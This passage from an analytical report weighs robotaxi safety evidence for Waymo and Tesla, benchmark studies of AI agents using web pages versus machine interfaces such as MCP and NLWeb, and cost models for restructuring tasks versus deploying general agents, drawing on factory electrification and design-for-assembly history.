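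In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano's group extended the work to 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction the group found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The 2026 study looked at the share of crashes each type makes up, which requires no mileage figures, and its results are consistent with that finding.

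Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) instead counted third-party liability insurance claims, in which someone other than the policyholder seeks compensation, and adjusted the human comparison for the zip codes where Waymo drove. Their first study, in *Heliyon*, covered 3.8 million miles. A later one covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicle technology explains little of the difference.

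Waymo's own figures, updated in June, cover more than 220 million miles through March 2026. By this count, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

Waymo employees took part in both series of studies, but insurance claims and police reports are separate kinds of evidence, and they support the same conclusion. There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the studies do not establish that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver.

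The mileage is still small for comparing death rates. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would lead to two or three over 220 million miles. At that distance, a service with half the human death rate would be hard to distinguish from one that had been lucky. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC15 that it may take a billion miles to know whether Waymo is safer. Ordinary driving would lead to about 12 deaths over a billion miles, enough for a large difference to show.

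The safety record also reflects the combination of car, map, chosen streets and remote staff. Waymo's June analysis covered five service areas and left out most of the cities it has opened since the start of 2026. None of the studies can be used to predict how the same car would perform on an unprepared road. California counted 201 Waymo collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of such data. The count includes any contact, however slight, so it can be used to track Waymo over time but not to compare it with human drivers.

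### Tesla's approach

Tesla aims to do without both detailed maps and lidar. Its cars use cameras and an end-to-end system, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. The company reasons that people drive on unfamiliar roads by eye, and that a network trained on enough driving could do the same. If so, Tesla would not have to map each city first, and expansion would cost much less.

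Tesla's driverless service started late but has grown quickly. It began with 10 to 12 supervised cars in June 2025 and had more than 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the service's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by September 3. In December the company claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total included supervised driving.

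In early November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla carries passengers with no safety monitor in the car. The others are Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report. All seven are in Texas or Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than most states do.

Tesla's best evidence may be in Houston, where Lambert put its service area at about 250 square miles after an October expansion. Waymo's Houston area was about 50 square miles in September and was not among those it enlarged in October. Tesla can evidently open a large area quickly, but its Houston service is also geofenced. Fort Worth was Tesla's first new city in about three months, even though it already ran driverless cars in neighboring Dallas. Tesla does without detailed maps but still has to introduce its service one place at a time.

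The safety of Tesla's approach is much harder to judge than its reach. At Waymo's California rate, a million miles would produce about six collisions of any kind, most of them probably minor. That is far too few to compare injury rates, so even if Tesla's first million unsupervised miles had no collisions, that would be weak evidence about its rate of serious crashes.

Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety standard. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot fully make up for poor sensing or missing maps. Waymo also uses the term "false summit" for trying to reach full autonomy by improving a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which is where Tesla started. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favor a company with Waymo's long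 head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still provide a faster route.

### More places or better driving?

Waymo's coverage may have grown because the company prepared more places, because its software drove better, or both. The company has long given much of the credit to its software. Waymo (2023) said that because it relied mainly on machine learning, each improvement reached the whole fleet and helped the company enter new cities faster. It has since replaced many specialized models with fewer, larger ones.

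The pace of expansion is consistent with this. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and took more than five years to reach six metropolitan areas, then added eight in about seven months. Adding eight that quickly would have required an enormous increase in staff if each had needed as much work as Phoenix. But Waymo also had more cars and more experience by then, and it prepares many cities at once. Its website lists 30 US cities, plus Tokyo and London, where it is driving, about twice as many as it serves.

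According to Hubbard's figures, the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter, and 47.9% of all its miles there had no passenger aboard. This may be another sign that Waymo was preparing for new territory, but a fleet that had outgrown demand would produce the same figures.

Freeways provide the clearest evidence that Waymo had to improve its software everywhere and then check it in each place. A car that enters a closed construction zone in one city may do the same in any other, so Waymo paused all freeway driving instead of just correcting one map. In August, after it had started returning to freeways, it still planned driverless tests on those in Dallas before taking passengers on them.

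A direct measurement would record the hours of mapping and testing each new city took, and how well the same software drove there before and after that work. Neither company has published such figures. Researchers are still working on how to adapt driving software to new cities, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper, concerns doing so without recording how people drive there. The size of a service area is a poor measure of preparation or ability, since it also depends on how many cars a company has and where it expects customers.

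## Machine-readable interfaces for software agents

Software agents are easier to test than driverless cars because researchers can give one AI model the same task twice, once through a website or program made for people and once through an interface made for machines. They have run many such experiments since 2025. People proposed rebuilding the web for machines before these AI models existed, and the first attempt mostly failed.

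### The Semantic Web

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and two colleagues proposed the Semantic Web, in which web content would be labeled so that simple programs could use it. In one of their examples, a program arranges a patient's physical therapy by comparing clinics' locations, ratings and free appointments. An ordinary web page's code specified where "$40" should appear and in what size, but did not identify it as the price of a session. Under the proposal, page authors would add three-part statements, such as "this session / has price / $40", and link each term to a published definition. A program could then combine statements from many sites without interpreting English text.

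Most web authors never added machine-readable labels to their pages. Labeling took time, and the programs that would use the labels hardly existed yet. Few people wrote such programs, because few pages had labels. Authors would also have had to agree on what to call things, much as shipping companies had to agree on container sizes. And anyone could attach a false label. Search engines already ignored the keywords that site owners added to their pages, because many owners listed popular but unrelated terms.

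Labels did spread where someone rewarded authors for adding them. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labeling things such as products and events. Search engines use the labels to show prices and ratings beside their results, which gives shops a reason to supply them. However, schema.org mostly describes content. *webMCP* (Perera, 2025) points out that it has terms for intentions such as buying but does not connect them to the buttons on a page. A simple program could therefore use the labels to find a price but not to place an order.

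### Reading pages made for people

Language models can read web pages without labels because they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text. A model can infer, for example, that "$40" next to "per session" is a price. Machine learning, the second of Autor's two routes, thus did much of what the Semantic Web was meant to do by changing the web.

Most current agents perceive a screen in one of two ways, according to *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026). Some use a vision model to interpret screenshots. Others read the accessibility tree, a text version of the screen that lists each button, link and field with its role, name and state. Operating systems and browsers produce this tree for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, so agents that use it benefit from restructuring done for a different purpose.

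Web pages made for people can be expensive for agents to read. Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. The full code of a web page can exceed a million tokens, and an agent may have to read a page at every step. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a 20-step task would cost about $40 at $2 per million tokens. Screenshots take fewer tokens but leave out anything hidden, such as the options in a closed menu.

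### The Model Context Protocol

Companies therefore returned to changing the environment. In November 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. A service that supports MCP runs a server that offers functions, such as "search products" or "add to cart", each with a description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software passes this list to the model, which chooses a function and fills in the inputs. The server then carries out the request and returns the result as structured data, so the model doesn't have to find buttons on a web page.

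A shared protocol also reduces duplicated work. Connecting each of 10 agents directly to each of 100 services would take 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent and each service needs only one, for a total of 110.

MCP standardizes less than the shipping container did. It fixes the format of the messages, but every service chooses its own functions. Lù and colleagues compared the servers for two sites that store code, GitHub and GitLab. To fetch a file, the GitHub server requires the project's owner and name, while the GitLab server requires a project number. A programmer would have to write different instructions for each, but a language model can read the two descriptions and supply what each server needs. MCP therefore avoided the long disputes over vocabulary that the Semantic Web involved, but only because it relies on a fairly general model at one end of the connection.

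Microsoft's NLWeb adds some of the missing standardization. A site that supports it accepts queries in ordinary language, such as a request for laptops under $1,000, and returns answers with schema.org labels.

MCP and NLWeb are examples of agent interfaces, which are built for machines to access software. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists their features as structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable execution. Wang and colleagues expect screens to remain alongside them, partly so that people can supervise agents and handle exceptions.

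### The case for rebuilding the web

Lù and colleagues argued that researchers had focused on adapting agents to a web made for people, and should help design one that suits agents. They proposed an "agentic web interface" that would offer the same high-level actions on every site. It would send an agent only what the task requires, so an agent browsing a photo gallery would not have to download 100 megabytes of high-resolution pictures. A queue would limit how many agents could use a site at once, to keep it fast for human visitors, and access controls would restrict what an agent could do with a user's account.

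They also wanted the interface to keep track of where the agent is in a task. Suppose an agent has requested a list of white shoes and now wants it sorted by price. They say an agent using MCP has to request the whole list again in the new order, whereas their interface would sort the list the agent already has. They deliberately offered no prototype, so the case for their design rests on experiments with other interfaces.

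The main practical objection to machine-readable interfaces is that site owners have to build them. Perera notes that many government and banking sites run on decades-old systems, that small sites have no engineers to spare, and that most owners earn nothing directly from helping agents. Some owners are instead restricting machine access. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. The paper proposes that sites publish versions for both people and agents during a long transition. Meanwhile, *Surfer 2* (2025) notes that agents often encounter software with no machine interface, which they can use only through the screen.

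### Four ways into an online shop

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) give the most detailed comparison of web interfaces in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They built four simulated electronics shops and stocked them with 4,421 offers taken from real web pages. They then tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor, finding a compact keyboard suited to remote work, or completing a purchase.

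Each model used four interfaces. It read the accessibility tree of ordinary HTML web pages, clicked links and filled in forms. With MCP it called functions that differed from shop to shop, and with NLWeb it sent each shop a question. The fourth interface was an index built by a search engine that had collected the shops' pages in advance and stripped out menus and formatting. Fetching text from such an index for a model to use is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

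Steiner and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (the share of the agent's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of right answers that it found):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

An agent that lists six of ten correct offers and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. These are the averages over the four models:

| | Web pages | Index | MCP | NLWeb |
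|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all tasks | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| F1, specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1, vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| F1, cheapest product | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| F1, cart and checkout | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 47,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.52 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| Seconds per task | 291 | 50 | 62 | 53 |

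Agents using the index, MCP or NLWeb scored about 0.09 higher on average than agents using web pages. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with a clear specification. When the request was vague, agents did slightly better with web pages than with the index or MCP. The reduction in token use was more consistent. On search tasks, web pages required two to five times as many tokens as the index and NLWeb. MCP reduced token use less, partly because the model had to interpret a different format from each shop.

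Some of the gain may come from better search rather than from machine-readable formats. The index, MCP and NLWeb all used a search method that matches products by meaning, while agents on the web pages relied on the shops' ordinary search boxes. A shop could improve its search box without building an agent interface. The agents also paid full price each time they reread the same text, although many providers discount repeated text. That discount would help agents on the web pages most. The shops did nothing to make their pages searchable through the index, but the agents still needed special functions to buy anything.

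Perera tested a lighter change, in which the site owner gives each page a small file listing its fields and buttons and what each one does. This cut token use by 54% to 79% across three kinds of task, and answer quality was almost unchanged, at 97.9% compared with 98.8%. But the original test pages had only 1,400 to 3,200 tokens, while Perera puts a typical page at 10,000 to 100,000, so the savings on real sites could be quite different.

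### Screens, functions or both

Desktop programs gave a less favorable result for MCP. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPWorld*, set 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, including a code editor and a 3D modeling tool. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had five minutes for each attempt. It completed 70.65% of tasks through the screen, 53.23% through MCP and 75.12% when it could use both. Success depended heavily on how many steps a person would need to do the task on screen:

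| Steps for a person | Screen | MCP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 90.41% | 63.01% | 90.41% |
| 5 to 10 | 72.29% | 51.81% | 74.70% |
| More than 10 | 35.56% | 40.00% | 51.11% |

MCP made no difference to the success rate on short tasks when the agent could already use the screen. On long tasks, it raised the rate by more than 15 percentage points, as we would expect from the hospital robot example. One function call can replace many clicks, which gives the agent fewer chances to make a mistake.

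MCP did poorly by itself mainly because the programs' servers offered too few functions, which accounted for 48% of the failures. If adding the missing functions had fixed all of those failures, the MCP agent would have completed about 76% of tasks, roughly the same as the agent that had both. This is an upper limit, since some of those tasks would probably have failed for other reasons.

The "screen" agent could also type commands to the operating system, a much older kind of machine-friendly interface, and this probably raised its score. Under 7% of its failures came from misplacing the cursor or failing to find something on the screen, and 73% came from faulty reasoning, so clearer buttons would have prevented very few of them.

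Models do not always use the functions available to them. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that MCP functions helped most models complete more tasks in fewer steps, though the gains varied. On the same benchmark, *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that even strong models called a function in only 36.3% of tasks. Training can help. In *ToolCUA* (2026), a small model trained to choose between the screen and functions completed 46.85% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 41.14% for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a separate set of 107 tasks, functions raised the trained model's score from 37.7% to 40.5% and lowered an untrained model's from 28.0% to 26.8%. These changes were about three tasks and one task, so they only hint that functions can distract a model that has not learned to use them.

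### Stronger models

Newer models handle screens much better than those in the 2025 comparisons. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) compared screens with text functions in four competitions, using the same model, inputs and software operations for both. The scores were within four points of each other out of 100, and the screen did better in two competitions. Unlike in MCPWorld, the functions covered everything the screen did, so missing coverage could not lower their scores. The paper also cites work in which the gap between the two interfaces narrowed from one generation of Claude models to the next. It predicts that capable agents will do equally well with either interface, although one may still be more efficient.

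An experiment from October shows that how a page is presented still matters to a strong model. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts live web pages into a standard set of objects, without any work by the site's owner. In a page's code, for example, a drop-down menu, its options and the words "clothing size" beside it may be separate elements. Using fixed rules and no AI model, the program combines them into one object that specifies the action, the choices and what the choices mean. The agent can then search the stored objects and act on any of them by its address.

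Kim and colleagues compared their system with three others, all running the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Their system scored highest on all six benchmarks, at similar or lower cost. On WebArena-Verified, which tests multi-step tasks on simulated websites, it completed 67.9% of tasks, compared with 57.8% for the best of the others. It averaged 15 steps per task across this benchmark and a second one for web navigation, while the others averaged at least 24. When the researchers removed the links between a page's information and the actions related to it, performance fell and costs rose.

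The November and October results are compatible. A strong model no longer loses much by clicking instead of calling functions, provided both offer the same operations. It still does better when words have already been matched to the controls they belong to. Kim and colleagues' program also gets around the site owner's lack of incentive, since whoever runs the agent can restructure its view of the web without anyone's permission, although the program cannot add operations that the site does not offer.

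### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Developers can also adapt the software around a model, often called scaffolding, to a particular environment. Scaffolding includes the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the program that decides when the model runs. Adapting it leaves the environment unchanged but, like restructuring, can leave fewer decisions to the model. If general models needed less and less scaffolding, that would suggest that other kinds of task-specific engineering may also lose their value.

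Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A general agent used the same code and instructions in every environment. A specialized agent had scaffolding written for these games. It organized observations by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted the game automatically after a loss. It had no extra information about the rules. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions taken, compared with a human reference. The last two columns here follow from Rodionov's figures:

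| Model and reasoning setting | General | Specialized | Gap | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 53.19 | 25.62 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 71.11 | 20.66 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.81 | 92.24 | 21.43 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.59 | 97.85 | 8.26 | 79% |

As the model improved, the advantage of scaffolding shrank by about two thirds in points, but it had to shrink because the strongest general agent was only about 10 points short of a perfect score. As a share of the points that the general agent missed, the advantage grew. A better model therefore made scaffolding much less important for a user who needs a puzzle solved most of the time, though it was still valuable for one who needs very few failures.

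A better model could also replace the specialized agent's design. At the extra-high setting, the general agent with GPT-5.6-sol scored about the same as the specialized agent with the older GPT-5.5 and used roughly a quarter as many tokens.

The game's description told the agent to restart after losing and to avoid restarting at other times, but the models did not always apply this rule well. When Rodionov had a script make that decision for a version of the general agent, the gap between that version and the specialized agent shrank by 34% to 60%. However, the specialized agent used 1.7 to nearly 7 times as many tokens as the general one, depending on the setting, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better procedures from the effect of more computing.

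### When the environment changes

Software changes constantly, and an agent that relies on a familiar setup may fail when it changes. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that work by typing commands. They took tasks that an agent had already solved and changed something its solution depended on. For instance, if the agent had saved its results in a folder, they might make that folder read-only. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable, but they didn't warn the agent about the change.

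All seven models tested did worse on all three sets of tasks when the environment changed. On the set with the largest drop, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 94.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 started slightly below GPT-5.4-mini, at 92.7%, but fell only to 74.7%. A model's success in a familiar environment therefore did not reliably predict its success in a changed one.

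GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models often detected that something was wrong but were more likely to repeat a command that had already failed.

Singh and colleagues then added to the instructions a description of the change, with no advice on how to deal with it. This recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Adding a notice that a folder has become read-only is a form of restructuring that takes very little work, comparable to updating the map when an electrician's cherry picker enters a Kiva warehouse. Training on altered tasks also helped, raising a small model's success on new altered tasks from 11.1% to between 27.6% and 29.5%.

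These figures overstate how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose each change to defeat a successful approach. They also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once after the change, which may inflate its score. Because they kept a change only if it broke the original scripted solution, a fixed program that followed that script would have scored zero on the altered tasks, while GPT-5.5 still succeeded about three times in four.

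### Cheaper general models or simpler programs?

In all of these experiments a language model operates the interface, so none of them shows that a simple program could have done the work. Steiner and colleagues' results do show that a machine-readable interface can more than make up for a weaker model when the task is to find a specific product. GPT-4.1 using the shop's MCP interface scored 0.88, cost 5 cents a task and took 10 seconds, while GPT-5 using ordinary web pages scored 0.83, cost 62 cents and took more than ten minutes.

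The result reversed when requests were vague. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.46 and 0.60, depending on the interface, while GPT-5 scored between 0.65 and 0.82, and reached 0.78 even on ordinary web pages. The interfaces spared agents from finding and operating controls, but agents still had to work out what the user wanted. For example, an MCP server can supply a keyboard's exact width, but the agent has to decide whether that counts as compact. Many of the remaining errors were similar near misses, such as returning a kit of several memory sticks when the user wanted a single stick of the same capacity, or treating "more than" as "equal to".

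An interface can make a language model unnecessary when a task requires no interpretation. For example, a short script can check a product's price every hour if the shop returns it in a fixed format. General models can now write that script and repair it when the format changes, and Lù and colleagues suggest that coding agents could also help build the new web interfaces. A company might then use a general-purpose agent only to set up a routine task and to fix it when it breaks, while a simple program handles the thousands of runs in between.

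## When rebuilding costs less than a general agent

A company choosing between rebuilding a task for a simple machine and giving it to a general-purpose agent has to consider how often the task recurs and how many other users share the agent's cost. A short formula helps compare the two options. The formula and its figures are invented for illustration.

### A simple cost comparison

Suppose a company spends F on restructuring a site, which then does T tasks over its working life. The machines cost r per task to run. A share e of the tasks are exceptions, which people handle at a cost of h each. The site's total cost is

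F + T(r + eh).

A general-purpose agent costs G to develop, and S sites share that cost equally. Each site also spends a on adapting the agent to its work and g on every task, so its total cost is

G/S + a + Tg.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Restructuring one site | $10 million |
| r | Running cost per task, restructured site | 5 cents |
| e | Share of tasks that are exceptions | 2% |
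| h | Cost of each exception | $1 |
| G | Developing the general-purpose agent | $2 billion |
| a | Adapting the agent to one site | $0.5 million |
| g | Running cost per task, agent | 10 cents |

Exceptions add an average of 2 cents per task at the restructured site, bringing the running cost there to 7 cents per task. For 100 million tasks, restructuring costs $10 million + $7 million = $17 million. If 100 sites share the agent, each pays $20 million + $0.5 million + $10 million = $30.5 million. If 1,000 sites share it, each pays $12.5 million.

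The two routes cost the same when

S = G ÷ (F − a − T(g − r − eh)).

For sites with 100 million tasks each, the break-even is $2 billion ÷ $6.5 million, or about 308 sites. A site with 1 million tasks would pay $10.07 million for restructuring, nearly all of it for rebuilding, and the break-even falls to about 211 sites. The agent compares better at small sites because F is spread over fewer tasks.

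At very high volumes, restructuring is cheaper regardless of the number of sites, even if a site pays nothing for the agent's development. The restructured site saves 3 cents per task, so it recovers the $9.5 million difference between F and a after about 317 million tasks. Over ten years, that is about 87,000 tasks a day, which a busy parcel hub might reach but a hospital's medicine deliveries would not.

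The result depends heavily on the exception rate. If 5% of tasks were exceptions instead of 2%, the restructured site would also cost 10 cents a task to run, and no volume of work would pay back the rebuilding. But the formula favors the agent by assuming that it never needs help. If people also had to handle 2% of the agent's tasks at $1 each, the break-even for the larger site would rise from 308 sites to 444.

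F includes more than the machine. MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Could Transform Manufacturing* (2012) lists what a conventional factory robot required: suppliers that delivered materials in a certain way, a factory designed around the robot, a cage, and often outside consultants to reprogram it. Few factories do enough repetitive work to justify this setup. According to *A Robot for the Every-Factory*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, most manufacturing operations are too small for a conventional robot to make economic sense.

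### When a vision system is worth building

The best evidence on how scale affects automation compares AI with human workers. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, which has the same combination of a large fixed cost and a small cost per task. They searched a US government database of occupations and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker had to be, estimated the cost of a system that matched this accuracy, and compared that cost with what employers paid for the same work over five years.

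Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. A camera system that did the checking would save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages. They estimate that the engineering for a typical system costs $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, the bakery would spend about $3 million to save roughly $72,000.

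Most American employers are in a similar position. If each company built its own systems, the vision tasks worth automating would account for only 23% of the pay for vision work. Even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If a single system did each task for the whole US economy, the tasks worth automating would account for 88% of the pay.

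Lowering development costs helped less than sharing systems between companies did. Svanberg and colleagues also tested a bare-bones case in which data and computing were free and a small engineering team did the rest. The share of vision work worth automating by individual companies rose only to 49%, because so much of that work is spread thinly across many employers.

Sharing a system among companies is difficult, however. Someone has to persuade thousands of them to use it, and Svanberg and colleagues cite a sales blogger's figure that as few as 20% of attempts to sell software to large businesses succeed. At that rate, the developer of the hypothetical agent would have to approach about 1,540 sites to sign up 308. Companies may also refuse to share the data that a system needs, and a system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not find tumors in ultrasound images. Brookings' *The Last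 Mile Problem in AI*, written by some of the same researchers, therefore predicts two phases of automation. Companies will first automate the tasks for which AI is already worth the cost, and will automate the rest only when new business models or much cheaper systems become available.

These estimates assume that engineers must train an existing model further for each task. A general model that could do the work without this training would avoid much of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models could often do so, partly because the models lack companies' private data. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its industrial parts from customers' photographs, and no outside developer would have had pictures of all the parts. They also expected progress in general models to slow, but it has not, so their figures probably overstate what many vision systems would cost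 today.

The group's newer model allows a company to automate part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the tasks and found that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating for individual companies. The fall from 23% to 11% does not show that automation became less attractive, because the two models differ. As in the earlier model, the share rose sharply when many companies used the same system.

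Most of the savings in the newer model came from partial automation, with people doing the rest of the work. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, and going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy. Site owners can therefore partly choose the share of exceptions, e. At the invented site with 100 million tasks, reducing exceptions from 2% to 1% saves $1 million, and going from 1% to 0.5% saves only another $0.5 million. At the site with 1 million tasks, going from 2% to 1% saves $10,000, so its owner would probably keep paying people to handle the exceptions.

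### Factories rebuilt for electric motors

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a company adopting AI would otherwise work as it had before. They noted that deeper changes could matter much more in the long run, as they did when factories adopted electricity.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American industry moved from this arrangement to a separate electric motor for each machine between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive saved energy, but Devine considered it more important that factories could produce more with the same capital and labor.

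*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, recounts that factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the rest of the system. Unit drive, which puts a motor on each machine, spread only in the 1920s. Machines no longer had to line up along a shaft, so owners could arrange them to suit the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. To get all these benefits, an owner needed a new building as well as new motors.

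The economic historian Paul David blamed much of the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". According to a summary of his *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Elsewhere, they appeared as old buildings wore out. Meanwhile, many owners added motors to their existing shafts and kept the old engines and belts idle, which tied up capital and held down measured productivity.

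The invented site shows why waiting to restructure can be sensible. Suppose people can do the 100 million tasks in the existing building for 15 cents each, or $15 million in all. Restructuring costs $17 million, so the owner should leave the building alone. If the building is worn out and an ordinary replacement would cost $4 million, continuing with people costs $19 million, and restructuring is cheaper even though the technology is the same.

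Past investment can discourage owners from adopting general-purpose agents in the same way. An owner who has already spent the $10 million to restructure a site no longer counts it when deciding whether to switch to an agent. With 100 million tasks still to do, an agent would have to cost less than 6.5 cents a task to replace machines that cost 7 cents, because the owner would also pay to adapt the agent.

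Skeptics have argued that electrification and computerization have little in common, but *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper restating David's argument, offers evidence against this view. The comparison is imperfect for software agents, which can start work through existing screens without a new building. But it suggests a flexible technology can increase the return on restructuring, because an electric motor could drive almost any machine, yet owners gained most from it when they rebuilt the factory to suit it.

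### A printer designed for robots

IBM's Proprinter, a dot-matrix printer from the 1980s, is an example of restructuring the object instead of the building. It had none of the usual screws, belts and pulleys, and its parts snapped together. *Case study* (Newman and Krakinowski, 1987), an account from IBM, presents the printer as part of a trend toward products that have few parts and are easy for an automated assembly line to make.

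This also made it easy to assemble by hand. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular Design for Assembly 1980s Style* (2021) describes a film in which an engineer builds the printer in a few minutes without tools. Most of the parts go straight down into place, so gravity helps. The engineers Peter Dewhurst and Geoffrey Boothroyd compared the Proprinter with a popular Japanese rival, the Epson MX-80, in *Design for Assembly in Action* (1987). Dewhurst and Meeker, in *DFMA*, give these figures:

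| | Epson MX-80 | IBM Proprinter |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and subassemblies | 152 | 32 |
| Assembly operations | 185 | 32 |
| Assembly time | 1,866 seconds | 170 seconds |

At a wage of $15 an hour, chosen only for illustration, the labor to assemble the Epson would cost $7.78 and the labor to assemble the Proprinter 71 cents. A robot that did all the assembly could save no more than these amounts. The figures come from the firm that sells the design method and may leave out some work. A commenter on Hackaday's article, who says he designed the screw that moves the print head, recalls that some parts arrived as subassemblies and that IBM assembled the printer in a specially built factory in Charlotte, North Carolina. The Proprinter's simplicity weakened the case for robots, but IBM may have kept using them.

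Boothroyd (1987), in *Design for assembly*, found the same pattern in a simpler product, a small metal assembly with 24 parts, 20 of them fasteners. He asked of each part whether it had to move relative to the others, be made of a different material, or be separate so that the rest could go together. A part that met none of these conditions could in principle merge with another. In the best design, only two parts remained, and they snapped together. These are the costs his estimates imply for assembling one unit:

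| Design and method | Assembly cost |
|---|---|
| Original, by hand | 98 cents |
| Original, by robot | about 38 cents |
| Original, by high-speed machine | about 14 cents |
| Two-part design, by hand | about 8 cents |

Redesigning the product and keeping the workers was cheaper than automating the original design, even with a high-speed machine making 2.4 million units a year. Automating the new design would save only about 4 cents more. Boothroyd called this a dilemma because companies often simplified a product to prepare it for automation, then found that automation brought little return. Standard containers and Kiva's shelves similarly reduced the savings from replacing crane drivers and pickers. A company choosing between a simple machine and a general-purpose agent should therefore also work out what the redesigned task would cost if people did it.

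Redesign is easiest before production starts. Boothroyd thought that changing an existing product just to make assembly cheaper would almost certainly not be worthwhile because of the cost of new tooling. A simpler product can also shift costs to its owner. Some Hackaday commenters remembered the Proprinter as reliable and easy to repair, but one recalled that the plastic holding a school's printers together became brittle and broke.

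### Who pays and who has to agree

Even a company that controls its whole factory may object to paying for changes that seem to benefit only the robots. In *The Strategic Approach to Product Design*, Whitney, Nevins and colleagues described this attitude among manufacturers in the 1980s. Assembly workers had always coped with late, damaged or badly fitting parts, but robots could not. Companies did not want to buy parts feeders or better parts for the robots, so they demanded "better and more intelligent, adaptive robots".

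Whitney and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because better parts also made a better product. They criticized the usual economic analysis for assuming that a machine and the worker it replaces differ only in cost. The invented comparison makes the same assumption. If restructuring also prevented $3 million in defects at the larger site, its net cost would fall from $17 million to $14 million, and the agent would need about 571 sites to break even instead of 308.

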